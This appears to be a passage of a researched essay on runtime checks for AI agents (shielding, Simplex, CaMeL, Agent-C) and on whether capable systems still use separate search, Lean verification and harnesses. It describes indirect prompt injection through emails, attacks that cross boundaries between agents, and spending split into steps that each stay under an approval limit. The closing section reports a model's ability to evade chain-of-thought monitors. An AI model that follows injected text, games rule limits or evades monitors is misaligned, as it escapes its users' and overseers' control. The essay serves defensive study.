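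Like quantilizing, this works only if harmful answers are rare to begin with.

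## What it costs to check an agent's actions against explicit rules

A company can check a solver's certificate before relying on the answer, but an agent that books flights, sends emails or steers a robot takes many actions in a row and can't undo all of them. Engineers can place a checker between the agent's decision and its execution to block any action that would break an explicit rule. The checker has to keep up with the agent, and it has to step in before a violation is imminent, because by then there may be no safe action left.

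### Shielding

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built rule checkers for agents that learn by trial and error. Developers supply a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment may respond to each action. A program compiles the two into a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

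The rule is in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of their test environments is a grid with bombs on some squares, where a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. If b means that the robot is on a bomb, the rule is

G ¬(b ∧ X b ∧ X X b).

A row of five squares can show how the compilation works. Squares 1 and 5 are safe, and squares 2, 3 and 4 have bombs. At each step, the robot can move left, move right or wait.

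1. The program lists every combination of a square and a count of the steps in a row that the robot has spent on bombs.
2. It marks every combination with a count of three, since the rule is then broken.
3. It marks any combination from which all three actions lead to a marked one. On square 3 with a count of two, every action leaves the robot on a bomb for a third step. On square 2 or 4 with a count of two, the robot can still step off, so these stay unmarked.
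4. It repeats the third step until it finds nothing new to mark, which here takes one more pass.
5. It forbids every action that leads to a marked combination.

Suppose there is a charging point on square 5. The robot moves from square 1 to square 2 and then tries to move right again. Standing on square 3 with a count of two breaks no rule, but the shield blocks the move because the robot would then be trapped. A checker that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the move and then had to forbid every next move. The rule itself makes the charging point unreachable, since crossing the row takes three steps on bombs, more than the rule allows.

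Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields forbid an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that nothing could later prevent, so a vaguer model makes the shield stricter. In another of their examples, a water tank must stay below 100 litres, and the inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres a second may flow in, and possibly none flows out. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could arrive. Often less would arrive, and opening the valve would have been harmless.

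Most of the computation happens before the agent starts. The shield for the 9 × 9 grid with bombs took two seconds to build, and while the agent runs, a shield only has to look up the safe actions for the current state in a table. That table can get very large because its size is roughly the number of states in the model times the number of states needed to track the rule. The water tank needed 602 states, but a model with 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion.

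In four sets of experiments, the shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones, and most of them learned faster. The main downside, according to the paper, is that shielding needs a model. A travel company could easily model a budget, but it has no model of which journeys are gruelling.

### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers have long used a related arrangement called the Simplex architecture. An unverified complex controller normally runs the machine, a verified simple controller is kept in reserve, and a decision module chooses which of them is in control. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions its use in pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its reserve controller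 performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states where this is possible recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for recoverability, which calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple one then took over for good.

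A car travelling at 20 metres per second whose reserve controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check. The car would then need about 43 metres in all, so the decision module must take control when an obstacle is any closer. With only one check a second, that distance rises to 69 metres. More frequent checks use more computation but interrupt the complex controller less.

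Performance suffers mainly while the simple controller is in charge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that also hands control back once the system is safe and stable. Verification is usually the larger burden, since the guarantee fails if either the simple controller or the decision module has a fault. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace the proof that the reserve controller is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands still provably avoided collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft.

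For a travel agent, the nearest thing to a recoverable state is a set of bookings it can still cancel. Once it has bought a non-refundable flight, stopping is no longer a safe fallback, because the customer may have a flight but no hotel room. Before the purchase, the decision module would have to confirm that the rest of the trip is available.

### CaMeL, and a program fixed by the user's request

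Agents built on language models have a further problem because they read text that strangers wrote. An email or web page may contain instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, treats language models as untrusted components inside an ordinary secure program, according to Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025).

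Suppose the customer asks for the cheapest hotel within a kilometre of her meeting, whose address is in her email.

1. A planning model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts the address, looks up nearby hotels, picks the cheapest and books it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls another language model, which can read the email but has no access to tools.
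3. The interpreter records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so it also labels the choice of hotel as depending on that email.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies. One policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward her documents, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything. Outside text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, and a false address could lead to the wrong hotel. Only the policies can catch such errors.

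CaMeL also relies on the planning model to turn the customer's request into a suitable program. If the program didn't match her request, whether through error or because the model was misaligned, the interpreter would still run it unless a policy forbade one of its steps. CaMeL therefore helps prevent outsiders from subverting her request, but it doesn't align the planning model.

### What CaMeL loses

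With the language model GPT-4o, CaMeL solved 53.6 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, while an unprotected agent solved 83.0 per cent. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report this comparison in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, where they propose a rival defence. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's result, so they copied it from its developers, and it has a margin of error of about ten points. The developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent (tokens are the units of text that models read and write). If those ratios hold for longer tasks, the overhead is a constant factor and so meets Christiano's minimum standard, but it is far above the 10 per cent he thought society could easily bear.

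Newer models lose less performance when their actions are checked. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL, the share of tasks solved fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

On a separate benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL had a downside and no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model is secure, because researchers using stronger tests have found successful attacks against every leading model they examined.

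The remaining successful attacks all occurred at a boundary between agents, where outside text from one agent became part of another's trusted instructions. Christiano had hoped for safe components that people could also combine safely, but here individually secure agents formed an insecure system. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but the change lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

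CaMeL completes fewer tasks largely because its planner must write the whole program before seeing any data. Developers must document the format of every tool's output so that the program can process it. A request such as "do what my manager's email asks" is even harder to handle because the necessary steps are in text the planner isn't allowed to read.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face this difficulty at nearly every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out branches for everything it might encounter. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. The best result retained 57 per cent of an unrestricted leading model's performance. Policies are also hard to write for these agents, because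 the same click can log a user in or delete her data, depending on what is on the screen.

### Rules that block or redirect an action

Other systems let the agent plan as usual and check each action it proposes. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. The checks take milliseconds.

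In tests covering ten categories of hazardous task, a simulated household robot without rules carried out up to 79 per cent of the tasks in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, but it also failed to complete about 7 per cent of the safe tasks it would otherwise have managed. One rule lets the robot pour water only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants. This stops it from pouring water onto a laptop, but would also stop it from pouring water into a sink if nobody had listed sinks.

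The rules flagged 333 programs from an agent that runs code, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on inspection. These programs came from requests designed to be risky, so in everyday work a larger share of flags could well be false alarms. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, so the rules would probably do worse against hazards nobody had described.

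Some rules concern the order of actions. For example, a shop's agent might be required to confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order. A checker that considers each action alone can't enforce this rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which keeps a record of the agent's actions and uses a relative of a SAT solver to check whether the next one would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate another action, in this case the identity check.

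On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Both models also solved more tasks, though part of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if the agent followed the policy. Still, steering the agent towards a permitted action wastes less than stopping it.

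*AgentArmor* (2025) analyses the record of an agent's run as if it were a program and loses only one point on AgentDojo. *AgentArmor* acknowledges that CaMeL offers a better defence in theory, because AgentArmor's analysis depends on a language model.

| System | Tasks | Solved without it | Solved with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | AgentDojo | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| AgentArmor | AgentDojo | 73% | 72% |
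| AgentSpec | Safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Retail and airline service | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C (GPT-5) | Retail and airline service | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The systems enforce different things, so the one with the smaller loss isn't necessarily better. AgentSpec blocks only the actions its rules describe, whereas CaMeL allows only actions in the program.

### Time and labour

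Checking an action against a finished rule takes little time compared with running a language model. *VIGIL* (2026) reports an average overhead of 4.38 seconds per run for a system that enforces the written instructions in an agent's skills (packaged guides to particular tasks). The check takes 0.27 seconds. A single language model call to translate the instructions into logic takes up 92.5 per cent of the overhead. The overhead stays about the same however long the run is, so it would add 2.4 per cent to a three-minute task and 0.2 per cent to a half-hour one. This meets Christiano's ideal of a proportional overhead that shrinks towards zero.

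Writing the rules takes more effort. CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent policies. Each new tool or change in company practice also adds work.

Language models can also write the rules. For the household robot, rules written by OpenAI's o1 were right about 96 per cent of the time when they flagged a hazard, but they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. A person could review these rules before use, though a bad rule is easier to spot than a missing one. *VIGIL*'s translation step carries a similar risk, because a solver will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

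### Harm spread over permitted steps

Suppose the travel company forbids any payment above €500 without the customer's approval. The agent can still spend €640 without approval by buying a flight for €420, a hotel room for €130 and a taxi for €90. A shield or Agent-C could prevent this by enforcing a limit on the running total, but only if someone has thought to specify one.

It is easy to write a rule that adds up money, but much harder to write one that measures how much a stranger could learn from fifty emails that are each harmless, or how dependent a company becomes on an agent that takes over one small task after another. Omitting these effects from the rules is more serious when an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan the rules permit, for the same reason that patches failed to stop the machine filling the cauldron.

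*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that an agent's current run will violate a safety requirement, instead of judging one step at a time. It bases the estimate on what it learns from records of past runs about how the agent tends to move between situations. The calculation adds only milliseconds. People still have to state the requirement, and because the estimate depends on the records, it could miss a gradual harm that appears in none of them.

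## Whether capable systems still rely on separate search and logic

Certificates, shields and rule checks work on something outside the network, such as a list of clauses or a proposed action. They help less if a system searches and reasons inside a network that people can't read. The safety of search and logic therefore matters more if developers still build them as separate parts.

Christiano began with learning partly because it was "currently the dominant component of powerful AI", as he put it in 2017 in the exchange under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. One view is that separate search and logic components have mattered less and less since then, because networks have learned to search and reason for themselves. The opposing view is that hand-written components still add a great deal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning,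 has argued that models increasingly depend on symbolic tools such as code interpreters to get past the limits of pure language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*.

### Board games with and without search

Board games provide the cleanest measurements, because researchers can switch off the search and leave the network unchanged. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports this comparison for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. With tree search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 2,130 implies that the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000. Even so, it was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search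 to beat a professional player and was rated 3,144.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to estimate how good each legal move is. It plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining later positions. Against people in fast online games, it reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, which used a different rating scale, it was rated 2,299. AlphaZero with 400 steps of search per move was rated 2,502, and Stockfish, a leading chess program built around search, was rated 2,706. The gap between the network and Stockfish means the network would be expected to score about 9 per cent of the points in games between them.

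The network learned its estimates from Stockfish, which spent a twentieth of a second on each of about 15 billion moves, or roughly 24 years of computing time. This is distillation from a slow, hand-written search. Training therefore depended on search, but the finished player used Stockfish only when the network rated several moves as almost certain to win. The network could otherwise keep switching between them without ever finishing the game, so Stockfish chose the move.

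A network may look ahead even without a search program around it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the network's own best move two turns later from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy, and disturbing this information made the network play worse. Looking ahead along one line is much more limited than searching a tree, but it is an example of the kind of process that Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce, and it would remain if the hand-written search were removed.

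### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to give a language model the kind of search that AlphaGo uses, and reported in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that the attempt failed. The language model divided its answers into steps, a value model guided a search over those steps, and DeepSeek trained both models on the results. A text can continue in vastly more ways than the few dozen moves a chess position usually offers, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value model that could judge individual steps, and without one, further rounds of search and training stopped producing improvements.

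The successful approach was to reward the model for correct final answers and let it learn how to reach them. This raised an early version's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model learned to write long solutions in which it tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again, so it did part of what a search program does as it wrote.

Hand-written components still mattered in two places. During training, simple programs compared the model's mathematical answers with the correct ones and ran tests on its code. These checks did not slow the finished model. At run time, a very crude form of search, taking the most common of 64 answers, raised the AIME score further, by almost 16 points to 86.7 per cent. It took 64 times as much computation.

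DeepSeek reported that tree search could improve a language model's answers at run time if the value model was trained beforehand, and that the difficulty was getting the search to improve its own value model. It didn't conclude that tree search can't work for language models, and one company's failed attempt is weak evidence about what others could do, though it fits the earlier finding that search is only as useful as its scorer.

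### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

The case for separate search is stronger where an exact checker can replace the learned scorer. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, proves theorems in Lean. A network suggests the next steps of a proof, a tree search selects which suggestions to pursue, and Lean rejects every invalid step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the human contestants had nine hours in total.

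A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 problems under the contestants' time limits. According to The Decoder, it wrote its proofs in ordinary language without any tools, including Lean and code interpreters, and three former medallists graded them. The scores aren't directly comparable because the problems differed between the two years. The Decoder also mentions hints that several agents may have worked together, which would be a kind of hand-written search. Still, the result was good evidence that a learned model could solve problems without Lean where Lean had recently seemed essential.

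AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a hand-written evolutionary algorithm decides which versions the models should build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dates from 1969. In a test without the evolutionary loop, the language models tried to improve the same initial program every time. The results were clearly worse, so the models alone did not account for AlphaEvolve's success.

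### What Lean added to the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) announced the release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, on average. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. It also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

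If OpenAI's account is right, no outside program directed a search over thousands of proof steps, the way one does in AlphaProof, though the agent could have written search programs of its own. The learned model found the proof, and people still wanted Lean, a hand-written program, to check it. OpenAI had already described this role for Lean in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where the model generated the arguments and the company helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

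Other researchers do use a checker as part of the work. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had language models write proofs for a large set of open problems directly in Lean, because the models' unreliability limits their use in research.

The need for a check became clear within a day of OpenAI's release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by thezvi. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have one. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but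 also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a careful human judge would accept many wrong proofs among thousands of attempts. If 372 of 4,000 proofs were right, a judge who accepted one in twenty of the wrong ones would accept about 181 wrong proofs, while Lean should accept none.

The best available figure for the overhead of formal verification comes from OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model spent about 88 hours finding a solution, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. That is an overhead of about 19 per cent, if an hour of each stage used similar computing power. This is one case, and more than half of the later results lack Lean proofs, which suggests that formalisation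 isn't always so easy.

A valid Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written argument it was based on is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When asked to write that argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

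Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

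This matters less to someone who only needs the theorem. The August document is 249 pages long (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026), but a reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and check only whether the formal definitions and statements match what the mathematicians meant. Anyone who wants to learn from the arguments, or to know how the model thinks, still has to read them.

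Learned models may also make hand-written solvers stronger. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the hardest SAT problems take exponential time. If the disproof is correct, SAT has faster worst-case methods than most researchers believed possible, though they may not be fast in practice. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, exists as a mathematical structure. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until the committee responsible for it is convinced that it is correct.

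### Two harnesses for the same model

A harness is the hand-written program around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what it can remember. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much a harness can matter. Players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's September 2026 results with two harnesses, at different settings for how much the model reasons.

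| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compress long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

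This is strong evidence that hand-written parts can change what a system achieves, but very weak evidence about search or logic. As ARC Prize describes them, neither harness generates candidate plans for Astra or proves anything about such plans. The adapter mainly saves the model from repeating its earlier reasoning. According to The Decoder, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company then roughly tripled that model's scores by switching on the same two features. Because both features changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

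Results with other harnesses are mixed. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per cent, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. But ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry, built on an open model, had its best run with all its extra components turned off.

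A third harness, PRO-LONG, is more informative about search because it let Astra write and run programs. Astra built a set of tools for each game, including planners and search algorithms. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict where patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize did not measure how much these tools helped, but their use shows that a learned model able to reason on its own may still choose explicit search when it is available.

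Search that a model writes itself raises different alignment issues from a planner that engineers installed, because the model chooses the goal, the scoring formula and the assumptions about how the world works, possibly in the middle of a task. An automated travel agent that wrote its own route planner could reproduce the scoring formula that led to a recommended night on the terminal floor, without any engineer seeing it. However, a person or another system could read the planner before it ran, since it would be a short program.

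### Reading a search log and reading a chain of thought

An explicit search can record every option it examines. In the earlier example of tree search, the travel company's log would list how often the planner tried the flight and the night train, and the average value it found for each. A reviewer could see which options the planner never tried and rerun the search with a different evaluator.

The search log would not show why the value function rated the flight above the train. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search per move, or 320,000 in a 200-move game of self-play. Most of those steps end in a number from a network, with no reasons attached, so even a complete record can explain very little. A SAT solver's proof is far more informative because every line follows from earlier ones by a known rule.

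Search can also produce a readable result when the record of the search is unreadable. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and the result was a short formula in ordinary code. Google preferred this to a trained network partly because engineers could understand and debug the formula, without having to follow the thousands of discarded versions.

Language models leave a different record, the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working on a problem. Unlike a list of visit counts, it can give reasons in words. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed the models' reasoning and actions in 160 replays to find out how they had earned their scores. But a model can do computation that it doesn't write down, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its action.

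Astra's notes in the Standard harness were compact but mostly legible. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms. Astra scored better with the Provider Adapter, but in that setup it also kept a reasoning state that ARC Prize could not see.

OpenAI's safety overview of Astra (September 2026) says that models of its class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack quotes a finding that Astra's monitorability was "significantly lower" than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI adds that most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The company also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in text about something else. But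 OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said the trend deeply worried him, because chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and has "no good substitute now".

Astra's architecture adds to the concern. It is a looped transformer, a network that can pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next piece of text, so it can do more computation without writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no readable reasoning remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable. A log of a hand-written tree search would stay complete however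 opaque the network guiding it became, but it would show only which options the network rated highest.
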